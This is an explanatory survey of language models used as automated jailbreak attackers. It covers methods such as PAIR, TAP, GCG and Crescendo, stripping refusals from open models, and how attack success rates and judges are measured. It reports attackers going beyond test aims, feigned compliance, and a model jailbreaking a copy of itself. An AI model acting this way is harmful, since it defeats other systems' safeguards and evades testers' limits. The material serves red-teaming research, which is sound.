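# Unaligned language models as automated jailbreak generators: how success is measured and what makes an attacker effective

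## How one language model attacks another

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train most public models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. An automated jailbreak generator is another language model that writes prompts designed to defeat that training. Models with the usual safety training often refuse to write such prompts, which is why unaligned attackers are of interest. These models write the prompts when asked, either because their developer never trained them to refuse or because somebody later removed the refusals. Safety teams use them to find weaknesses before release, but a person who wants the forbidden help could use them too.

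### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A model that has only learnt to predict text from a large collection of documents rarely refuses anything. Developers train it to refuse afterwards. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's replies, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, replaces much of the human comparison with criticism written by a model. With enough harmful requests to practise on, the model learns to identify a request as harmful and decline it, which *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a refusal mechanism. Producing the practice material takes work. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts from a variety of fields wrote by hand the prompts that exposed failures in early versions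 of GPT-4.

Models are trained to be helpful as well as harmless, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on testing models through long conversations, repeats two reasons that Alexander Wei and two co-authors gave in 2023 for why safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's helpfulness against its harmlessness. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can handle far more kinds of input than its safety training covered. For example, a model may understand a request in an uncommon language even though the request is unlike anything it learnt to refuse.

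A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search problem. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here P can be any text, LLM(P) is the model's reply to P, and JUDGE is some test of whether that reply fulfils the goal. A reply can fail this test even if the model doesn't refuse. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a request for how to cut down a stop sign. If the model answers with instructions for making a stop sign, it has not refused, but the jailbreak has still failed.

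People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak by its aim, which is to get content that the model's safety training forbids, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or its user with the attacker's text. Injection works because the model fails to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted input. In direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, and the model reads it later while working for somebody else.

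If hostile text makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, the attack is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the bot has broken the shop's rules but no safety rule. A person who talks a model with no application around it into giving forbidden help has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection, since there were no instructions to override. Some attacks are both. The attacker also tends to differ. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, who controls the model's input directly.

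### Attacker, target and judge

An automated jailbreak needs an attacker, a target and a judge, as *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) explains. The attacker is the language model that writes the attempts. The target is the model under attack, which some papers call the victim or the defender. The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a model, a simpler program or a person. One model can fill two of these roles.

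The basic loop comes from PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) presented in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained the target model to refuse to give recipes for onion soup.

1. A researcher gives the attacker a standing description of its job, together with the goal: get a recipe for onion soup.
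2. The attacker writes a prompt. The target declines.
3. The judge compares the reply with the goal and scores it 1 out of 10.
4. The prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker, which writes a short assessment of what went wrong and then a new prompt.
5. This time the target offers a page on the history of onion soup, without quantities or method. The judge gives it 4, and the attacker tries again.
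6. The third reply contains a full recipe. The judge gives it 10 and the loop stops.

If no attempt works, the loop ends after a fixed number of tries. In PAIR, the attacker uses the full record of earlier attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. A human tester would have the same advantage by opening a new chat for each try.

The judge's scores guide the attacker during the loop. Afterwards, the same judge or a different one decides how many goals the attacker reached, which is the basis of the attack success rate (ASR). Panfilov and colleagues let the attacker model grade replies during the attack, then had a judge outside the loop score every reply for the final count.

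### Access to text and access to weights

In the soup example, the attacker only sends prompts and reads replies, as any customer of a chatbot can. This is called black-box access. White-box access means having the target's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A program with the weights can calculate how a small change to a prompt would alter the probability of a compliant reply, and use the result to improve the prompt. The best-known method of this sort, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023 and adds a string of characters, usually gibberish, to the request. An attacker can also develop a prompt without any access to the target, by working against a different model and then trying the prompt on the target. If it works there, the attack is said to transfer.

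Attacks using the two kinds of access differ greatly in time and cost. Chao and colleagues report that GCG needs about 256,000 queries and nearly two hours on a specialised processor for each goal. PAIR took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents when targeting the open model Vicuna-13B. GCG's gibberish is also easy to detect. When they put a filter for improbable text in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%.

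It is less clear whether access to the weights makes attacks more successful. Panfilov and colleagues consider white-box attacks typically more effective. Against Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with unusually thorough safety training, Mehrotra and colleagues list a success rate of 54% for the white-box attack GCG and 4% for their own black-box method. But Chao and colleagues, who used different requests and a stricter judge, measured only 2% for GCG on the same model. This comparison isn't possible on a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights private and gives outsiders access only to text. Attackers that need only text are therefore very important in practice.

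### From human testers to automated ones

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. People first red-teamed language models by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write half a million questions for a chatbot that ran on the same model, and a smaller model to classify the answers as offensive or not. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive answer, more than 18,000 in all. They then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for offensive answers. The rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

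This was not quite jailbreaking, because the chatbot's polite behavior came from a written prompt and there was no refusal training to defeat. The researchers were also looking for any offensive answer rather than for help with a set goal. Human testers were still used after this work. Later in 2022, Anthropic released 38,961 attacks written by people with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In that study, models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but the other types of model did not.

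Once chatbots reached the public, users began to write jailbreaks by hand and share them. Collecting and refining these was slow, and according to *JailbreakBench*, research largely moved to automation for that reason. Four methods from 2023 and 2024 automate what human testers do and recur throughout the later literature. PAIR refines one prompt over repeated attempts. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from Mehrotra and colleagues, searches over several prompts at once and discards the unpromising ones. PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), introduced by Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, rephrases a request persuasively. Crescendo, introduced by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, works over several turns of a conversation.

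By October 2026, automated red teaming was the standard way to find jailbreaks at scale, according to *Red-TTT* (2026). The paper divides current methods into those that make more attempts during the attack and those that train a stronger attacker beforehand, as OpenAI did for *GPT-Red* (2026).

### HarmBench

The early papers were hard to compare because they used different requests and different judges. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups among them. To make results comparable, they published HarmBench in February 2024, with a fixed list of harmful requests, a fixed procedure and a judge. Much of the later work on attackers uses it.

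HarmBench contains 510 test requests, which it calls behaviours. They fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. Of the 400 that use text alone, 200 are self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a passage of context that the request refers to. The remaining 110 involve an image. The context matters because many older test requests could be answered with a web search. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for each of 20 requests sampled from AdvBench, an older set, and found answers to half of them. The same kind of search found no answers to 20 of HarmBench's contextual requests.

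For most requests, HarmBench's judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the researchers trained, and it agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. It counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the result is faulty, such as a program with bugs. This helps measure a target's safety training separately from its competence, but it also means that a HarmBench success doesn't prove the help would have worked.

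The first large comparison tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack did badly against at least one model, but no model was strong against all of them. The comparison left out the filters that many products place around their models. Mehrotra and colleagues tested one such filter, Llama Guard, and found that it lowered TAP's success rate against GPT-4 only from 90% to 84%.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of models that refuse legitimate security work, criticizes benchmarks of this type for treating every refusal as a good result. The criticism is fair, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. *JailbreakBench* guards against this by pairing each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic.

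### Why the first attackers were weakly trained open models

PAIR mainly used Mixtral 8x7B as its attacker, and TAP used Vicuna-13B. Both are open models with little safety training, and neither was the most capable model of its day. Panfilov and colleagues explain that such models were chosen because those with stronger safety training typically refuse to take part in red teaming. When Zeng and colleagues asked models to rephrase harmful requests, the models often refused, so the team trained a version of GPT-3.5 for the task on between 100 and 230 examples. They remark that simply asking might have been enough with access to a model without guardrails.

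Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on 100 requests with Vicuna as the target, changing only the attacker. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of the requests, Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5, which they list as the largest of the three, on 69%. They suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back and that the open models were easier to keep to the output format PAIR requires. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, so it only suggests that an attacker's reluctance lowers its success rate.

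Crescendo was an exception, since Russinovich and colleagues automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker. Each of its messages looks innocent on its own, so GPT-4 probably had less reason to refuse. GPT-4 also judged the replies, and in that role it sometimes acknowledged that the target had completed the task but refused to declare a success, citing its safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to catch such cases. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues had similar trouble with Llama-3-8B, which often refused to act as a judge.

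Willingness to attack also varies between model families of similar size. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the attacker's role 25% of the time, while three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models refused about 0.1% of the time or less. The experiment used the same weights for attacker and defender, so some of Llama's caution as a defender may have carried over into its attacks. Such differences can distort any ranking of attackers, because a capable model that refuses the role will score poorly. Panfilov and colleagues therefore removed the refusals from 22 open models before comparing them.

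## What makes an attacker "unaligned"

An attacker is "unaligned" if it writes jailbreaks when asked, whatever the reason it complies. Removing the refusals from an open model is only one way to get such an attacker. Calling the model willing means only that it produces the attack, not that it wants anything or that the attack is any good.

### How a model comes to be willing

The clearest case is a base model, such as the Gopher model that Perez and colleagues used in 2022. It was trained only to predict text and was never taught to refuse or to follow instructions, so users have to give it a text to continue.

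Weakly trained open models, such as the attackers in TAP and PAIR, follow instructions, and Panfilov and colleagues call such models "helpful-only". The term more often means a developer's internal model that was trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Outsiders normally have no access to these internal models. In one experiment in *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's researchers used one as the attacker, giving it a prompt but no training in how to attack.

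Outsiders can get an unlocked version of a model that its developer released with refusals in place. People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals, and researchers still do this in their studies, as in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026).

Other attackers still have their refusal training. A person can sometimes persuade such a model to help, as Kritz, Robinson and colleagues did in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025). Some models will help when simply told that the task is ordinary red teaming. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) needed an attacker for a system that plans its jailbreaks over several turns. They tried a number of models and told them explicitly that the task was red teaming, but most still refused. Only Alibaba's Qwen-3 models complied consistently across the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The two cases are hard to separate,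 since an honest explanation of the task is also a kind of persuasion.

### Willingness without harmful aims

None of these attackers needs harmful aims of its own. In AI safety, "misaligned" usually describes a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The person who sets up a jailbreak attack chooses its goal, and a helpful-only model would help strengthen a target's defences just as readily. A model with harmful aims might refuse every request to write a jailbreak to look safe.

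The attackers in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* are harder to classify, because they helped knowingly. Kritz and colleagues wanted a model whose own messages described the work as jailbreaking, rather than one that believed it was writing fiction or doing something harmless. In one log, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that the consequences could be "catastrophic" if an easily available model gave the requested help, and then planned how to push the target further. The researchers call it arguable whether this is misalignment, since the model justified the attack as a safety test of another model, which in this case it was.

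They still advise using these attackers only in controlled environments, because if the target could run code or reach the internet, an attacker might push it well past what the testers had allowed. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a blog post from Scale AI, where the team worked, reports that the attackers were sometimes unexpectedly aggressive and went beyond the aims of the test. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the model had set itself a goal.

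### Which models agreed

Kritz and colleagues persuaded the models through conversation to act as attackers. Scale AI explains in an ethics statement that the researchers withheld the key prompts because it is easy to turn a model into this kind of attacker.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, compares five models as attackers against GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed to act as attackers and were the strongest. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku also agreed, but it never succeeded on more than 20% of the 50 HarmBench requests. The June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused extremely often, and even when it agreed, it often went back to refusing within the next few messages. The later Sonnet was more willing than the earlier one, so a developer's newer model is not always more reluctant to act as an attacker.

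According to the first version of the paper, the fifth model, GPT-4o, was willing to take part but surprisingly bad at writing jailbreaks, possibly because the researchers' instructions didn't suit it. The blog post states only that GPT-4o "was not able to red-team", which a reader could easily take for a refusal. The appendix to the paper's second version supports the first account. It describes a test on 40 HarmBench requests that measured agreement separately from success. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed after fairly short conversations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku took much more persuading. Yet Sonnet was very good at the job once it agreed, and GPT-4o was among the worst. There are too few models here to establish a general rule, but the results show that a model's willingness to write jailbreaks doesn't always match its ability.

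The second version also covers newer models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misread its role and refused. Several models agreed and then backed out, which the researchers call "regret". In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often, usually while planning its first attack. OpenAI's o3 mostly "regretted" attacks it had already carried out, when backing out made little practical difference.

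The experiment is limited in two ways as a measure of willingness. First, the researchers counted a model as agreeing if its first reply after receiving its strategy contained no typical refusal phrases. A model that agreed and later withdrew would still pass this test, and according to the appendix, the June release of Sonnet typically did withdraw. Second, the researchers developed their conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it unchanged on the other models, so a model that refused might have agreed in a different conversation.

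### Hard cases

A model may refuse a harmful question yet agree to jailbreak another model into answering it. Such a model is an unaligned attacker by the definition above. Kritz and colleagues regard this as a weakness in refusal training, because a model may resist helping with a jailbreak less than it resists the harmful request itself. The target can even be a fresh copy of the attacker. Once persuaded, Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke a copy of itself on 91% of 200 requests, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on only 14.5%.

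Panfilov and colleagues had the reverse problem. When told to get a harmful answer out of a target model, some of their unlocked models wrote the answer themselves. These models no longer refused, but they weren't attacking the target either, and the team had to correct this before the main experiments. A model can be willing to answer harmful requests without being willing to attack another model, or the other way round.

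Willingness is more useful to treat as a rate than as a yes-or-no property, because a model may agree to attack and later withdraw. Rahman and colleagues report a completion rate, the share of goals for which the attacker wrote a usable attack message instead of refusing or ending the exchange. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the rate over 100 goals was 16%, 21% and 17% against three different targets. Refusals can also persist in a model modified to remove them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one such Llama variant refused the attacker's role about 7% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

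The most troublesome case is a model that appears to comply but never attacks. As an attacker, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes refused openly, either at the start or partway through the conversation. At other times it returned output in the required format and held a long exchange with the target without making a real attempt at a jailbreak. This is effectively a refusal, but a search for refusal phrases would miss it.

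Half-hearted compliance also looks much like incompetence. GPT-4o's poor results in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* could come from a lack of skill, unsuitable instructions or half-hearted compliance, and researchers can't tell which from its success rate alone. The cleanest check would be to run the same model on the same task with and without its refusals. Outside researchers can do this with open models but not with closed ones.

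### What unlocking costs

Such a comparison is fair only if removing the refusals leaves the model's other abilities intact. Panfilov and colleagues tested this by running benchmarks on all 22 of their models before and after unlocking. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems, and IFEval measures whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The table gives scores in per cent for seven of the models.

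| Model | MMLU-Pro, before → after | GSM8K, before → after | IFEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 63 → 62 | 93 → 90 | 75 → 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 56 → 60 | 82 → 86 | 70 → 54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45 → 46 | 80 → 75 | 61 → 43 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 57 → 56 | 90 → 87 | 66 → 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60 → 59 | 91 → 93 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40 → 39 | 76 → 67 | 49 → 38 |
| Vicuna-13B | 27 → 25 | 29 → 29 | 28 → 24 |

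Unlocking the models barely changed their general knowledge. No model's MMLU-Pro score moved by more than four points, and the two changes of that size were gains. GSM8K scores moved by five points or less for 18 of the 22 models. One of the exceptions, a 50-point rise for Qwen-2.5-3B, is an artefact of the marking. The original model scored very badly when the test accepted answers only in a strict format, but did about as well as the unlocked version under looser marking.

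Unlocking usually makes a model worse at following instructions. IFEval scores fell for 20 of the 22 models. The average drop across all 22 was about seven points, and Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B each lost 18. This matters for an attacker because it has to keep to an output format and a role over many messages. Llama-3.3-70B showed no measurable change. Models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters often wrote incoherent or repetitive text after unlocking, and the team had to adjust the procedure for them by hand.

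Scores in some subjects changed more than the MMLU-Pro totals, which stayed steady. Qwen-2.5-32B gained 18 points in chemistry and 13 in engineering, and lost three in psychology and four in law. Unlocking is unlikely to have taught the model chemistry, so the gains probably reflect a change in how it presents its answers. Qwen-2.5-14B lost seven points in psychology while its total fell by only one. Small losses in psychology could matter more than their effect on the total, because Panfilov and colleagues found that social-science scores correlate most strongly with an attacker's success.

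These figures may understate how much removing refusals weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. They come from models that the team had already trained further to stop them from answering the harmful question themselves, and that training may have restored some of the lost ability. A helpful-only model avoids the problem because its developer never trained it to refuse.

### Why a willing attacker may still fail

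The relation between willingness and success can be written as a simple product. Let w be the share of goals on which the attacker makes a real attempt, and s the share of those goals on which it succeeds. If the target refuses the harmful request when someone makes it plainly, then

ASR = w × s

Llama-3.3-70B made a real attempt on 16% of goals, so its success rate couldn't be above 16%. Rahman and colleagues add that the attacks it completed were typically weak, because its reluctance affected their wording too. The smallest Qwen-3 model in the same study, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, averaged a 65% success rate. Llama-3.3-70B's benchmark scores barely changed when Panfilov and colleagues removed its refusals, so it probably already had the ability to do better.

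In that sense, willingness is necessary for a useful attacker if the attacker is a language model that can tell what it is being used for. GCG has no attacking model that could refuse, and Crescendo requires less willingness because its steps look innocent. Partial willingness can be enough, because a user can run the attacker again after a refusal, although this won't help much if it refuses the same goals every time.

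This condition is a practical obstacle for researchers. Rahman and colleagues write that reproducible red teaming now depends on whether a compliant model happens to be available. They decided against unlocking other models, partly for lack of time and partly because they consider removing safeguards sensitive work that belongs in controlled settings. As a result, their findings describe Qwen-3 attackers and may not hold for more capable ones. They also propose an experiment, not yet run, that would vary the attacker and record both its completion rate and its success rate, to measure directly how much reluctance limits an attacker.

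The evidence is better for s, the other factor in the product. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed to attack and then failed on at least four requests out of five, so its weakness was mostly in s. Panfilov and colleagues tested 22 unlocked models, which still differed widely in success, and the more capable ones generally did better.

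## What an attack success rate measures

An attacker's measured success rate also depends on the researchers' choice of goals, number of attempts, target settings and judge. Any of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR against Llama-2-7B on 50 requests. The success rate was 88% according to one judge and 8% according to another, based on the same replies.

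### Counting goals and attempts

Suppose researchers have n goals and let the attacker make k attempts at each. Let s(i, j) be 1 if the judge counts attempt j at goal i as a success, and 0 if it doesn't. With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate is the average of these results:

ASR@1 = [s(1,1) + s(2,1) + … + s(n,1)] / n

With several attempts, researchers usually count a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. If max means the largest of a set of numbers, then

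ASR@k = [max(s(1,1), …, s(1,k)) + … + max(s(n,1), …, s(n,k))] / n

Despite its name, the attack success rate is a share of goals, not of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025).

How fast ASR@k rises with k depends on how the successes are spread across the goals. If each attempt at goal i succeeds independently with probability p(i), all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p(i))^k. The expected ASR@k is therefore the average of 1 − (1 − p(i))^k over the goals.

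If each attempt against a target succeeds with probability 0.1, whatever the goal, ASR@1 is 10% and ASR@25 is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. If instead attempts succeed with probability 0.2 on half the goals and never succeed on the other half, ASR@1 is still 10%, but ASR@25 is half of 1 − 0.8^25, or about 50%, and further attempts will hardly raise it. The table adds a third target, on which attempts always succeed for one goal in ten and never succeed for the rest.

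| Attempts per goal | All goals fall with probability 0.1 | Half fall with probability 0.2, half never | One in ten always falls, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

A one-attempt test can't distinguish these targets. It can also rank attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who can retry. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4.1-mini on 159 HarmBench requests. At one attempt, a model trained to write adversarial text did better than random changes to the request's letters and capitalization. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

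Feng and colleagues also worked out how to predict such results without making all the attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, the share of goals still standing then shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). After measuring ASR@n with a modest number of attempts n and estimating α from the same data, researchers can extrapolate:

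ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

For example, if ASR@100 is 70% and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4, or about 88%. Across 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, predictions from 100 attempts per goal differed from the measured ASR@1000 by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes each goal's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12 points. This method assumes that if all 100 attempts at a goal fail, every later attempt will fail too.

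All of this assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the attack produced the same prompt every time and the target ran with its randomness switched off, so 100 attempts were close to one attempt repeated 100 times. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each goal by the number of attempts. In its main tests the result was between 0.97 and 1.

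Attackers that learn from failure, as in PAIR, violate the assumption in another way, because a later attempt may be much better than the first. ASR@k is still valid for them, but the formula for independent attempts doesn't predict it. What counts as an attempt also varies. It can be a single message or, as in the work of Kritz and colleagues, a conversation of several turns.

### Other ways to add up the results

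*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts succeed, so the expected rate is the average of p(i)^k and falls as k grows. With two attempts, the three targets in the table would score 1%, 2% and 10%. This rate measures how reliable an attack is, but ASR@k better indicates what a persistent attacker could get, provided the attacker can recognise the reply that worked.

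Many attacks also have settings, such as which template to use. A researcher can report the success rate of the best single setting, or count a goal as reached if any setting reaches it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that these two figures differed by 18 to 33 points for two families of attack on three targets.

A different kind of test measures how many jailbreaks are universal, meaning that a single prompt works for many goals. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five areas of misuse. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each model. They found 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals count prompts instead of goals, so they aren't comparable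 to an ASR@k.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They start from an analogy with clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, for whom the figures are only estimates. Similarly, an ASR on 100 goals estimates the success rate over a wider population of goals.

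That wider rate has no definite value until the researchers specify a threat model. In the paper's definition, a threat model has three parts:

- a success criterion, which states exactly which replies count as harmful;
- a distribution of goals, which describes the harmful requests of interest and how common each kind is;
- a set of conditions, such as the attacker's access, information and resources.

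What an attack success rate measures also depends on the rule for combining attempts. With one attempt per goal, it is the probability that the attack meets the success criterion on a goal drawn at random from the distribution, under the stated conditions. In practice, the judge and the list of test goals only approximate the criterion and the distribution.

A comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A comparison of three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another fails this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity well, so the test goals must represent the intended goals and the judge must apply the intended criterion.

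Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. That paper introduced Generation Exploitation, which keeps the request the same and varies the settings that control how the target picks its words. The paper reported success rates on Llama-2-13B of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request, eight from each of 49 settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG had a single reply. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the prompts that GCG produced along the way.

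A rerun of the experiment used the same 100 requests but drew 49 replies to each one at every setting. On Llama-2-13B, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at every setting except the highest temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose clearly with temperature.

The reason is the same as in the worked example. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others moved from practically zero to slightly above it, so the average hardly changed. If a request's success rate rises from 0% to 2% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts rises from 0% to 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the gain came from combining varied replies with many tries, rather than from settings that made the model more vulnerable on any one try. The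 result was less clear on the smaller Llama-2-7B, where the one-attempt rate also rose with temperature.

In a second case, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each method about 50 tries per request but sending the plain requests only once. On Llama-2-7B, one of the safest models in the comparison, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. Most of the methods scored below 60%, and the best scored 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once.

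The 83% is probably too high, because it comes from the classifier that Huang and colleagues released. In a similar test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. The same classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, while a stricter judge counted 50% and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. None of these requests had succeeded when sent once, so repetition alone produces a large gain even by the lowest count. If an attacker gets 50 tries, its success can be credited to skill only if it does better than sending the plain request 50 times.

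The number of replies each method is allowed can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that puts the request inside a story with one that repeatedly rewrites it. The story method had a success rate of 32% with one reply per request, and the rewriting method had 64% with up to 25. When each was allowed up to five replies, the story method's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

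Researchers often copy the success rates of older methods from earlier papers, which allowed a different number of attempts. Kritz and colleagues gave their attackers up to ten conversations with each of nine strategies, and compared the results with rates from other papers, including one for a method that made 100,000 attempts per request. They warn that these comparisons are meant only to show that their attackers have real ability, and that comparisons between their own attackers matter more.

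The choice of requests can also undermine a comparison. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against the policy and found that answering one would clearly have violated it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model was able to do something. Comparing success rates across kinds of harm is also risky, because nobody has checked that the requests in each category are equally hard. A model may look weak on adult content and strong on hate speech because the adult content requests were milder.

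### Errors by the judge

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges in common use:

- Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A classifier trained on human preferences gives each reply a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme from 2024.

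Under StrongREJECT, the judge decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply scores

(specific + convincing − 2) / 8

and again counts as a success above 0.5.

The judges' scores differed most for an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data. Its success rate, averaged over three targets, was 96% by keyword matching, 63% by the classifier and 3% by StrongREJECT. It ranked first of eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

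No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier gave the story attack a 0% success rate on every target, while StrongREJECT gave it 37% on average. The judges may apply different criteria, so researchers need replies labelled by people to tell which judge is wrong.

Two error rates describe a judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is T, then for one attempt per goal

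expected ASR = TPR × T + FPR × (1 − T)

A judge can therefore make two equally safe targets appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% on both targets and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one target and 76% and 16% on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The paper also cites a published case in which the choice of judge changed the order of two models. A rule-based judge counted an attack as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

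The formula is also useful for checking a paper's own margin of error. Two doctoral students labelled 300 conversations to check the judge in *ATTCK-R*, the study of multi-turn attacks described earlier. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. From these labels, *ATTCK-R* estimated a false-positive rate of about 12% and a false-negative rate of about 15%, and concluded that its success rates were accurate to about 2.5 percentage points. With those error rates, however, the margin holds only if the true success rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. The judge would measure a true rate of 90% as 78%, and a true rate of zero as 12%.

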